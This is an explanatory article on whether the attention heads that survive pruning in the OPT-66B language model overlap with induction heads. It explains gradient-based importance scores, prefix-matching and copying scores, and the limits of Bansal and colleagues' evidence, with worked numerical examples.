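# Overlap between pruning-resistant heads and induction-like heads in large language models

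## Attention heads, in-context learning and the claim of a small core

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all are transformers, which stack many similar layers. Each layer contains small components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A large model has thousands of heads, and many seem dispensable. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) traces this finding to studies from 2019, in which researchers removed a significant fraction of transformers' heads with little harm to performance.

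In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) repeated the pruning on OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They found that they could remove about 70% of the heads before the model got much worse at learning tasks from its prompt, and they described a "core nucleus" of components that matters for this ability. If such a core exists, the two main candidates for the heads in it are induction heads, which find and copy repeated text, and function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task.

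### What a head reads and writes

A transformer keeps a vector for each token in a text, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries. The vector starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds to it. This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers use but that does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

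An attention head working at position $i$ reads the residual stream at that position and all earlier ones, and adds this to the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes to position $j$. The weights at each position sum to one. Two separate parts of the head are at work in the formula:

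- The query-key part sets the weights, and so determines where the head looks. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each candidate position, and the better a key matches the query, the larger the weight.
- The output-value part, the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head passes on from the positions it looks at.

The two can concern quite different things. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that pick up some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head passes on a property of the word but little else about it.

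Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so deleting a head removes one term from a sum. The consequences are harder to predict, because every later component then receives a slightly different input.

Each layer also has a feed-forward block (often called an "MLP" in the literature), which transforms the vector at each position separately and cannot move information between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mostly routing and combining information across the text, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming it and retrieving facts. The feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and are much harder to remove than heads. Bansal and colleagues could remove only about 20% of them with little loss of performance. A "small core" of heads therefore means a small set of heads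 working alongside most of the feed-forward blocks.

### In-context learning and its two measures

In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Bansal and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt that pairs dogs with "bark" and lions with "roar", then gives "ducks". A capable model continues with "quack". Nobody trained the model on this exercise, so it has to infer the task from the two pairs.

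The most direct measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few solved examples. It depends on which tasks the researcher picks.

The other measure uses no tasks. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so lower is better. Loss usually falls as a text goes on because the model has more context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared the average loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the 50th, and called the result an in-context learning score. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) renamed it the token-loss difference to avoid confusion with few-shot accuracy.

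Confusing the token-loss difference with few-shot performance matters because the two measures can disagree. Olsson and colleagues found a token-loss difference of roughly 0.4 nats in nearly every model they examined with more than one layer, which is equivalent to giving the right token about one and a half times the probability. A two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had about the same difference, although larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. This seems to be because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so it is already present at token 50 and the subtraction cancels it.

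In the same work, switching off most of the non-induction heads in small models without feed-forward blocks increased the token-loss difference, probably because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction and so had more to gain from context. This measure can therefore improve when the model gets worse, so it needs careful interpretation.

The disagreement also affects which heads look important. When Yin and Steinhardt switched off function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell but the token-loss difference barely changed. Switching off induction heads had roughly the opposite effect. A claim that a head "matters for in-context learning" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

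### Pruning and ablation

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a model, here whole attention heads, usually to get a smaller model that still works. Ablation means switching off a part to learn what it did. The two operations can be identical in practice. To prune a head, Bansal and colleagues set its output to zero, so its weights have no effect and can be deleted too. Researchers use pruning to find out how much of a model can be removed, and ablation to find out what breaks when a chosen part is removed.

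Two kinds of ablation matter here. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. The choice can change how important a head appears. Suppose a head adds almost the same vector to the residual stream for every text. The vector carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers were trained with it always present. Zero ablation removes the vector and may disrupt those layers, which would make the head look important. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between texts, which for this head is almost nothing.

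Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing can push a model into internal states it never normally enters, which can undermine conclusions about the part under study. Yin and Steinhardt preferred mean ablation for this reason, though their main findings also held under zero ablation. Pruning cannot use mean ablation, because a deleted head contributes exactly zero. A head could therefore survive pruning partly because later layers depend on the constant part of its output, even if mean ablation of the same head would have little effect.

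Removing a single head can also understate its importance, so a weak effect is poor evidence that the head does nothing. If two heads do similar work, removing either one alone may change very little, and later components sometimes compensate for a missing head.

### How an induction head works

A text can have the form "A B ... A", where A and B are any two tokens. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, for example, A could be "Mrs" and B could be "Dursley" (treating the name as one token for simplicity). At the second "Mrs", the model must predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads do this together in very small transformers with two layers and no feed-forward blocks.

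1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from wherever it is. At B it looks at A, and it writes information about A into B's residual stream. The vector at B now holds two facts: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head is at work on the second A. Its query amounts to a search for A. Its keys, however, come from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position matches a search for A. Most of the attention goes to B. The output-value part then copies B's identity into the residual stream at the second A, and this raises the probability that the model predicts B.

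The induction head depends on the shifted keys. With ordinary keys, a search for A would find the first A itself, and the head would copy A instead of the token after it. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head can only use what a head in an earlier layer has already written. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that also needs an earlier head. That head finds the previous copy of A and passes on its position, and the induction head looks one place further along.

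The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so induction heads work even on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence. It attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and raises that token's probability. The rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. As induction heads formed during training, models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

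For pruning, the most important detail is probably that induction heads depend on other heads. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found could not work without a previous-token head, which does not itself meet the definition of an induction head. Pruning that removed the previous-token heads would therefore disable the induction heads, even if it kept all of them.

### What Olsson and colleagues claimed

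Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models, made up of small ones with one to six layers and a full-scale series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during the same early period of training in which the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

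However, they ran ablations only on the small models. The causal evidence for those models is strong, especially for the ones without feed-forward blocks, where nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. For the large models the evidence is mostly correlational, as they said, and something else that develops at the same time could explain part of the jump. Their result is a good reason to look for induction heads among the heads that remain after pruning, but it does not establish how much a large model's few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads.

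Function-vector heads, the other candidate, come from a separate line of work that includes *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). When the examples in a prompt have scrambled answers, inserting such a head's average output from intact prompts helps the model recover the correct answer, which suggests that the output encodes the task itself. Researchers still distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026).

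### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The heads that survive pruning are induction heads" can mean at least three things.

- The survival claim: induction heads tend to survive pruning, more often than other heads do.
- The composition claim: most of the surviving heads are induction heads or function-vector heads.
- The sufficiency claim: induction heads and function-vector heads alone, with every other head deleted, would be enough for in-context learning.

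An invented model with 100 heads shows how far apart these are. Suppose a researcher prunes the 70 least important heads, with this result:

| Kind of head | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 6 | 5 |
| Function-vector | 4 | 3 |
| Other | 90 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

The survival claim holds, because five of the six induction heads remain, compared with fewer than a quarter of the "other" heads. The composition claim fails, because induction and function-vector heads make up only 8 of the 30 survivors. If the researcher also deletes the other 22 survivors, and these include the model's previous-token heads, the induction heads can no longer match the current token to earlier ones. Few-shot accuracy then collapses, and the sufficiency claim fails too.

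The composition claim also depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a head as an induction or function-vector head. Only ten heads counted as either, so they could make up at most a third of the 30 survivors. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of heads on each score, which in this model would mean at most four heads, or 13% of the survivors. With that cutoff and 30% of the heads surviving, the composition claim is false whatever the importance scores are. A looser cutoff could make the claim true, but it would also count heads that do rather little induction.

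The composition claim also doesn't establish the sufficiency claim. If 28 of the 30 surviving heads were induction or function-vector heads and the other two were the only previous-token heads, the composition claim would be true, but the sufficiency claim could still be false. The sufficiency claim could also be true and the composition claim false, since eight heads might be enough by themselves while the other 22 survive only because the researcher stopped pruning at 30.

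## How heads are ranked for pruning and scored for induction

The claim that the heads that survive pruning are induction heads is based on two separate measurements. The first ranks heads by how much the model's answers seem to depend on them, and researchers prune the lowest-ranked heads first. The second scores heads by how closely they behave like induction heads on random text. Bansal and colleagues made both measurements on all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. The ranking uses no information about induction and the induction scores use no information about tasks, so the method does not guarantee that the two will agree.

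### The direct importance score

The obvious way to find out whether a head matters is to remove it and see how much worse the model does:

$$\text{direct score}(h) = \text{accuracy with } h \;-\; \text{accuracy without } h$$

If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and 68% with one head removed, that head's score is two percentage points. A score of zero means the model is just as accurate without the head, as long as all the other heads are present. A negative score means the model is more accurate without it.

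Scoring heads directly takes a lot of computation, because every head needs its own run through the dataset. Bansal and colleagues used 14 tasks, mostly question answering, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and gave the model zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt. Scoring 4,608 heads on each of these 42 combinations would take nearly 194,000 evaluations of the whole model. They used the direct score only for the model's 64 feed-forward blocks, and estimated the importance of the heads with a method that needs less computation.

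### The gradient importance score

The less compute-intensive method uses the model's loss on the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens and excluding the prompt's. It uses loss instead of accuracy because it requires a quantity that changes smoothly, and accuracy doesn't, since an answer is either right or wrong.

Let $A_h$ be the output of head $h$ on one example, written as a single list of numbers covering every position in the text. Multiplying $A_h$ by a number $\xi$ makes the loss a function of $\xi$, written $\mathcal{L}(\xi)$. The model is intact when $\xi = 1$, and the head is removed when $\xi = 0$. The quantity of interest is $\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1)$, the rise in loss when the head is removed.

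Measuring $\mathcal{L}(0)$ would again take a separate run for each head. The slope of the loss at $\xi = 1$ is much cheaper to get, and following a straight line with that slope from 1 down to 0 gives a first-order estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) \;\approx\; -\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\xi}\right|_{\xi=1} = \;-A_h^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}$$

The last step uses the chain rule. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial A_h$ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the head's output. The formula multiplies each output number by its slope and adds the results. Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, 2 and −1, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.1.

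The importance score is the average size of this estimate over the examples in a dataset, ignoring its sign:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\,A_h^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the correct answer. One forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (calculating the gradients, as in training) over the dataset score every head. For OPT-66B, this replaces 4,608 evaluations per dataset with roughly one.

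### What the gradient score leaves out

The score has no sign. The table shows the estimated change in loss from removing each of three invented heads, on two examples.

| Head | Example 1 | Example 2 | Plain average | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harmful | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mixed | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

All three heads get the same score. This is intended for the mixed head, which has a clear effect that a plain average would hide. But the harmful head also ranks as high as the helpful one, even though the model would do better without it. Pruning that starts with the lowest scores will keep both, so some heads may survive because they work against the correct answer. The direct score would have given the harmful head a negative value.

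The score also takes no account of interactions between heads. Suppose two heads do the same job and either is enough, so that the loss depends on their multipliers like this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_1, \xi_2) = 2\,(1-\xi_1)(1-\xi_2)$$

With both heads present, the loss and its slope in either direction are zero, so both heads get an importance score of zero. Removing one head does not raise the loss, but removing both raises it to 2. A researcher who trusts the scores will rank both heads last and prune them together. The direct score also fails to show that removing both heads does harm.

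Finally, the estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from $\xi = 1$ to $\xi = 0$. It works best for heads whose removal has little effect, which are the heads that pruning removes first. It is weaker evidence about the order of the heads near the top of the ranking.

### Where the method came from

The gradient score for heads comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They worked with two much smaller models, an English-to-French translation transformer and Google's BERT, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They noted that their formula was equivalent to an existing method for pruning convolutional networks. They found the absolute value "crucial" because without it, large positive and negative contributions from different examples could cancel out.

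"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first scores each head directly, by how much the model's performance changes when that head alone is removed. In the translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those 8, the translations got better. The paper then ranks all the heads in each model by this direct score and by a gradient-based score, and compares the two rankings by removing heads 10% at a time. The gradient ranking was faster to compute and gave better results.

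Noise is one likely reason for this result, which may seem strange because the direct score measures what the gradient score only estimates. Removing most heads barely changed the quality of the output, so their places in the direct ranking were largely a matter of chance. The gradient score uses the size of the effect on each example, so it can still separate heads whose removal never changes a final answer.

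With the gradient ranking, Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply after that. They also compared each head's importance on the original test set with its importance on a second test set of a different kind, and found a correlation above 0.5 for both models. This was early evidence that some heads are important in general, and Bansal and colleagues later looked for the same pattern across tasks.

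Michel and colleagues normalized the heads' scores within each layer, dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. This puts layers on a similar scale, so a layer with small gradients doesn't lose nearly all its heads. The formula that Bansal and colleagues give doesn't include this step. If they didn't normalize, the surviving heads could be concentrated in certain layers partly because scores there are higher overall.

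### Pruning in steps of 10%

Bansal and colleagues pruned OPT-66B as follows, separately for each task and each number of solved examples.

1. They calculated the gradient score of every head in the intact model.
2. They sorted the heads from least to most important.
3. They removed the bottom 10%, about 460 heads, and measured the model's accuracy.
4. They removed the next 10% from the same list, measured again, and continued.

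They also averaged each head's scores over all 14 tasks to get a single ranking for general use.

This procedure greedily removes the heads that appear least important and never restores one. It also never updates the ranking, so even after 70% of the heads are gone, the order still depends on scores computed with all 4,608 in place. The accuracy measurements show how far pruning can go, but they don't affect which heads are removed next.

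The heads that survive 70% pruning are therefore the 30% with the highest gradient scores in the intact model. The experiment did not test each head's importance as others were removed, though the term "pruning-resistant" can suggest that it did. It does show that the top 30%, as a group, are enough to keep accuracy roughly unchanged with the feed-forward blocks in place.

Outdated scores could matter a good deal. If two heads do the same job, removing one makes the other essential, and a fresh calculation would move it up the list. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) recalculates scores after every removal for this reason. It also scores heads differently, by multiplying the sizes of the gradients for each head's query, key and value weights. In BERT, removing about 80% of the heads this way lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 90.1%. However, the paper compares its method with random removal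 and with a criterion based on how concentrated each head's attention is, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from recalculating. It also tests only BERT and three related models, all far smaller than OPT-66B.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that greedy pruning is suboptimal and say they did not aim to find the best method. Recalculating the scores after each of the 4,608 removals would have taken a great deal of computation, but doing so after each 10% step would have added fewer than ten scoring runs per ranking and shown how stable the ranking was. A better procedure could probably remove more than 70% of the heads, and it might keep a somewhat different set.

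### The prefix-matching score

The induction scores, which don't involve tasks, measure both parts of what an induction head does. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and it raises that following token's probability.

The prefix-matching score covers the first half. Bansal and colleagues calculated it for each head in these steps:

1. Remove the most common 4% and the rarest 4% of tokens from the vocabulary, then draw a random block of between 25 and 223 different tokens.
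2. Write the block four times in a row, which gives a text of 100 to 892 tokens, and run the model on it.
3. At each position from the second copy onward, find every earlier copy of the current token. Add up the head's attention to the tokens that came right after those copies.
4. Average this sum over all the positions, then over 100 random blocks of different lengths.

The model can't predict random tokens from anything it memorized in training, so a head that attends to the right position must be using the repetition.

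This example uses invented attention weights and a block of four tokens, A B C D, written twice. Scoring starts at position 5 because the tokens at positions 1 to 4 do not repeat any earlier token.

| Position | Token | Earlier copy at | Token after that copy | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 1 | B, at 2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | B | 2 | C, at 3 | 0.8 |
| 7 | C | 3 | D, at 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | D | 4 | A, at 5 | 0.5 |

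The prefix-matching score is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.65. If the block appeared a third time, position 9 would hold another A, matching those at positions 1 and 5. If the head gave 0.3 of its attention to position 2 and 0.4 to position 6, position 9 would contribute 0.7. A head can therefore get the maximum score whether it puts all its attention on the token after one earlier copy or divides it among the tokens after several.

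The repeated block has to be reasonably long. With a two-token block, the text would be A B A B, and the token after the current token's earlier copy would always be the one just before the current token. A previous-token head would then get a perfect score without matching anything. With blocks of at least 25 tokens, the target token is at least 24 positions back, so previous-token heads score close to zero.

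### The copying score

The copying score tests the second half, using logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities. Bansal and colleagues used random sequences of 100 to 892 different tokens, this time without any repetition. They fed each sequence directly through a head and converted the head's output into logits, and then into probabilities, as if it were the output of the whole model. At each position they then did the following:

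1. Find the token that gets most of the head's attention.
2. Take the probabilities of all the tokens so far, subtract their mean, and replace negative results with zero. What remains is how much the head favors each token.
3. Divide the amount for the most-attended token by the total for all the tokens so far.

The score is the average over positions and sequences. Here is the calculation for A B C D, again with invented numbers. Position 1 is omitted because it has only one token and nothing to compare.

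| Position | Most-attended token | Probabilities of the tokens so far | Above the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | A 4%, B 2% | A by 1 point | 1 |
| 3 | A | A 2%, B 5%, C 2% | B by 2 points | 0 |
| 4 | B | A 1%, B 7%, C 4%, D 0% | B by 4 points, C by 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

The copying score is (1 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. Position 3 contributes 0 because the head attended mainly to A but promoted B instead.

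The copying score doesn't depend on whether the head attends to a useful token. A head that always attends to the current token and raises the probability of that same token would get a perfect copying score without doing any induction. Copying is therefore a much less specific sign of an induction head than prefix matching, and a head needs high scores on both to count as one. This matters for OPT-66B, where many more heads scored highly on copying than on prefix matching.

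### How other researchers calculate the scores

Bansal and colleagues adapted both scores from Olsson and colleagues, who used ten sequences built from blocks of 25 tokens. Bansal and colleagues' longer texts suit OPT-66B, which has a context window of 2,048 tokens. Olsson and colleagues also rescaled the copying score to run from −1 to 1. They used the logits directly, whereas Bansal and colleagues' pseudo-code first converts them to probabilities.

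More recent work often leaves copying out. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, studied how models recall lists in order, using a score that they trace partly to TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library for examining the insides of language models. The text is a block of $N = 1000$ common tokens written twice, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a(N+k,\; k+1)$$

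where $a(N+k,\, k+1)$ is the attention that the second copy of the block's $k$-th token pays to the token after the first copy. This is the calculation in the first worked example, except that it leaves out the last position. With two copies there is only ever one right place to look.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also wrote each block twice, but with only 8 to 20 tokens per block.

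The choice of length changes what a low score means. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would do no induction, but some of its attention would fall on the right tokens by chance. The last column of the table gives that head's score, summing attention over the earlier copies as Bansal and colleagues do.

| Source | Tokens per block | Copies | Separate copying score | Score of an evenly spread head |
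|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | Yes | 0.03 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 | 4 | Yes | 0.004 to 0.03 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | No | 0.0007 |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 | 2 | No | 0.03 to 0.09 |

A score of 0.05 would be chance level in one version and about 70 times chance level in another. A fixed cutoff such as 0.1 therefore doesn't carry over between studies. Rankings of heads within one model are probably more robust.

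A head's score can also depend on whether a special start-of-text token comes before the repeated blocks. Olsson and colleagues included one and reported that, without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores. They mistakenly left it out of their own copying test. The pseudo-code that Bansal and colleagues published adds no such token, so their scores may be too low for some induction heads in OPT-66B.

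Some wordings of the definition have also been wrong. In September 2022, Olsson and colleagues corrected two passages that had the direction of the match backwards, but their description of the scoring procedure still refers to attention on tokens that "preceded" the earlier copy. Following that literally would mean measuring attention to the token immediately before the earlier copy, whereas an induction head attends to the token immediately after it. Bansal and colleagues' pseudo-code measures attention at the correct position.

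### Why attention alone is not enough

An attention-only score tests a head's query-key part but not its output-value part. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters.

In one study, researchers estimated how much each training text contributes to forming an induction head. They measured this with a "probe", a formula for how well the head does its job. Their main probe measured how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the correct next token, so it depended on the whole head. As a check, they replaced it with a prefix-matching probe that depended only on the query-key part. They then retrained small models with changes to the training data based on the texts each probe selected. The texts selected with the query-key probe had a weaker effect on induction heads than those selected with the full probe.

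This suggests that attending to the right token is only part of what an induction head learns. The evidence is indirect, since it concerns the training texts that help a head form and barely addresses whether prefix matching selects the wrong heads. The retraining experiments also used models of at most 160 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than OPT-66B.

The same work supports prefix matching for the narrower purpose of finding induction heads. Chen and colleagues showed a 14-million-parameter model three random tokens, then a gap, then the first two tokens again. They set an induction head's output to zero and recorded how far the logit of the third token fell. During training, this drop closely followed the head's prefix-matching score. This suggests that, at least in a very small model, a head with a high score helps produce the right token.

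### Behavior and mechanism

All of these scores describe behavior, and none proves that a head belongs to a particular circuit, meaning a set of connected components that together produce the behavior. Olsson and colleagues chose a behavioral definition because the weights of large models with feed-forward blocks are much harder to analyze. In small models without those blocks, they checked that both scores correlated well with measures taken directly from the weights, but no comparable check exists for OPT-66B.

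The simple rule behind the scores misses part of what an induction head does, even in a circuit that researchers understand. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described a test of the rule in a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues. In a two-layer model, he and his colleagues replaced an induction head's attention with an idealized version that attended only to the first token and to exact matches of the "A B ... A" kind. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. Letting the rule match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The prefix-matching test can't distinguish a head that matches one token from a head that matches two, because every token in a random block is different and both heads will attend to the same position.

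Unlike the gradient score used to measure importance, the induction scores ignore the size of a head's output. Prefix matching measures shares of attention and copying is a ratio, so a head could score well on both while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. The gradient score would rank such a head near the bottom. A head with high induction scores can therefore be pruned early even when both measurements are correct.

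The scores also differ on the heads that induction heads rely on. Both induction scores give a previous-token head almost no credit for the matching it makes possible. The gradient score can give it credit, because the gradient at its output includes every effect on the loss through later layers, such as the effect on an induction head's keys. Even if the model needs induction to do a task, the important heads should therefore include some that score close to zero on prefix matching, and the two sets should overlap imperfectly.

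## How far the two sets overlap in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues have reasonable evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores in OPT-66B survive pruning more often than other heads. Their results don't show that induction heads make up most of the survivors, and simple arithmetic makes that unlikely. It is also unclear whether induction heads survive because they do induction, or only because they are among the heads that have much effect on a typical prompt.

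### How many heads the model could lose

OPT-66B has 64 layers with 72 heads each. Bansal and colleagues chose it because it was the largest openly available model of its type at the time. They tested it on 14 tasks, giving it zero, one and five solved examples for each. The tasks include science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), and eight tasks from SuperGLUE, a standard language benchmark.

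Average accuracy across the tasks changed little until about 70% of the heads had been removed. This amounts to about 3,226 heads, containing more than 15 billion parameters, and leaves 1,382 heads in the model.

Most individual tasks followed the same pattern. With no examples in the prompt, however, accuracy on the SuperGLUE tasks WSC and CB was higher after 70% pruning than before. Both datasets are small, so a few changed answers can move accuracy by several points. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, the intact model already had low accuracy. A model that is close to guessing can't get much worse, so tasks like this can make the average look steadier than the model's abilities are.

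### Agreement between tasks

To test for a general core of heads that matter for many tasks, Bansal and colleagues compared the importance rankings for each pair of tasks using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. Every correlation was positive and statistically significant. But with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of 0.04 would pass the significance test they used, so significance alone is little evidence that the rankings are similar.

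The task that agreed least with the others was ReCoRD, which involves reading long passages. For two pairs that include it, Bansal and colleagues also counted how many heads the tasks share in their top 30%:

| Pair (no examples in the prompt) | Rank correlation | Shared heads in the top 30% | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD and COPA | 0.13 | 71% (about 980 heads) | 30% (about 415) |
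| ReCoRD and Winogrande | 0.13 | 76% (about 1,050 heads) | 30% (about 415) |

These overlaps are far above chance. The pairs are also among those with the weakest correlations, so Bansal and colleagues did not choose them to make the result look stronger.

However, the two columns of results fit together badly. The natural explanation is that the tasks agree about which heads matter, while the order of the thousands of unimportant heads is mostly noise. But noise can't bring the correlation down to 0.13. If two top-30% sets share a fraction $o$ of their heads, and the order within and outside those sets is unrelated, the rank correlation is

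$$\rho = 0.9\,(o - 0.3)$$

This gives 0.37 for an overlap of 71% and 0.41 for 76%. A value of 0.13 would require the two rankings to differ systematically somewhere. For example, the roughly 400 heads that are in the top 30% for ReCoRD but not for COPA could rank near the very bottom for COPA, and vice versa. That is possible but strange, and Bansal and colleagues don't discuss it, so the overlap figures are somewhat uncertain until someone recalculates them.

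They also tested the agreement more directly, by pruning the model with one task's ranking and measuring its accuracy on another task. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on COPA, Winogrande and ReCoRD was almost unaffected up to 50% pruning, whichever ranking they used. Beyond that, pruning with ReCoRD's ranking sharply reduced accuracy on COPA and Winogrande. At 70% pruning, the heads kept for ReCoRD include 71% of the heads that COPA's own ranking would keep. This was evidently not enough to preserve accuracy on COPA, so at least some of the missing heads matter.

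The gap was smaller with one example in the prompt and disappeared with five. This is some of the better evidence for a shared core, because it concerns what the pruned model can do and doesn't depend on how overlap is counted. It also suggests that the core is more general with several examples in the prompt.

The ranking averaged over all 14 tasks was tested on two tasks that had not contributed to it, MathQA and LAMBADA. On MathQA it performed within one or two percentage points of the task's own ranking, but on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it did noticeably worse. On ReCoRD, at 70% pruning, the averaged ranking worked better than ReCoRD's own, which suggests that single-task rankings contain a fair amount of error.

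### Agreement between prompts with and without examples

Bansal and colleagues made the same comparison within each task, between prompts with different numbers of examples. Averaged over the 14 tasks, the rank correlation was 0.39 between zero and one example, 0.37 between zero and five, and 0.41 between one and five. If the rankings have a bell-curve relationship, a correlation of 0.4 means they share about half of their top 30%.

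That is moderate agreement, considering that only the number of examples changed. Whether the prompt contained any examples made little difference. If heads were important mainly because they retrieve answers from the examples, the zero-example ranking should differ from the other two much more than they differ from each other, but it differs only slightly more. Many of the important heads probably do something more general, such as processing the question. Induction heads could contribute to this, since a long question or passage also repeats words.

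### Measuring overlap by retained capacity

None of these results involves induction. To bring it in, Bansal and colleagues added up the prefix-matching scores of all 4,608 heads and called the total the model's capacity for prefix matching. They then tracked how much of this total was left as they pruned the least important heads first. Let $s_h$ be the score of head $h$, and let $S_p$ be the set of heads still present after pruning a fraction $p$ of them. The retained capacity is

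$$R(p) = \frac{\sum_{h \in S_p} s_h}{\sum_{h} s_h}$$

Suppose a model has five heads with scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Pruning two of the heads that score 0.1 removes 40% of the heads but leaves 80% of the capacity.

The natural baseline is the case where score and importance are unrelated. Each head then has the same chance, $1-p$, of surviving, whatever its score, so the expected retained capacity is

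$$\mathbb{E}[R(p)] = \frac{\sum_h (1-p)\, s_h}{\sum_h s_h} = 1-p$$

On a graph this is a straight line from 100% down to zero. A curve above the line means high-scoring heads tend to be important, and a curve below it means they tend to be unimportant. The same calculation works for copying scores.

The curve for prefix matching was above the line. Much of the capacity remained after the first 20% of heads were pruned, and it declined steeply only after 40%. The least important heads therefore do very little prefix matching. The capacity was also generally higher when Bansal and colleagues pruned with a ranking from prompts that contained examples. This fits the idea that induction heads help a model use examples, although some may matter because they also act as function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt found in other models.

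Copying capacity fell quickly and steadily from the start, so even the least important heads had a good share of it. Bansal and colleagues pruned the heads in order of importance, so a straight-line decline means that copying and importance are unrelated, and a few heads could still do most of the copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the decline as almost linear and concludes that nearly all heads can copy, but it mistakenly states that the heads were pruned in order of their copying scores. Its conclusion would follow from that order, because only equal scores would then give a straight line. On either reading, a high copying score does little to identify the heads that survive.

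### What the prefix-matching curve leaves open

Bansal and colleagues plot the curve but don't state its value at 70% pruning, the level that matters for the surviving heads. The curve falls steeply after 40%, which is a reason to doubt that the value is very high. If 90% of the prefix-matching capacity remained at 40% pruning, and the capacity then fell at a constant rate to zero at 100%, 45% would remain at 70%. That is more than the 30% expected by chance, but the model would have lost more than half of its prefix matching while its average accuracy had hardly changed.

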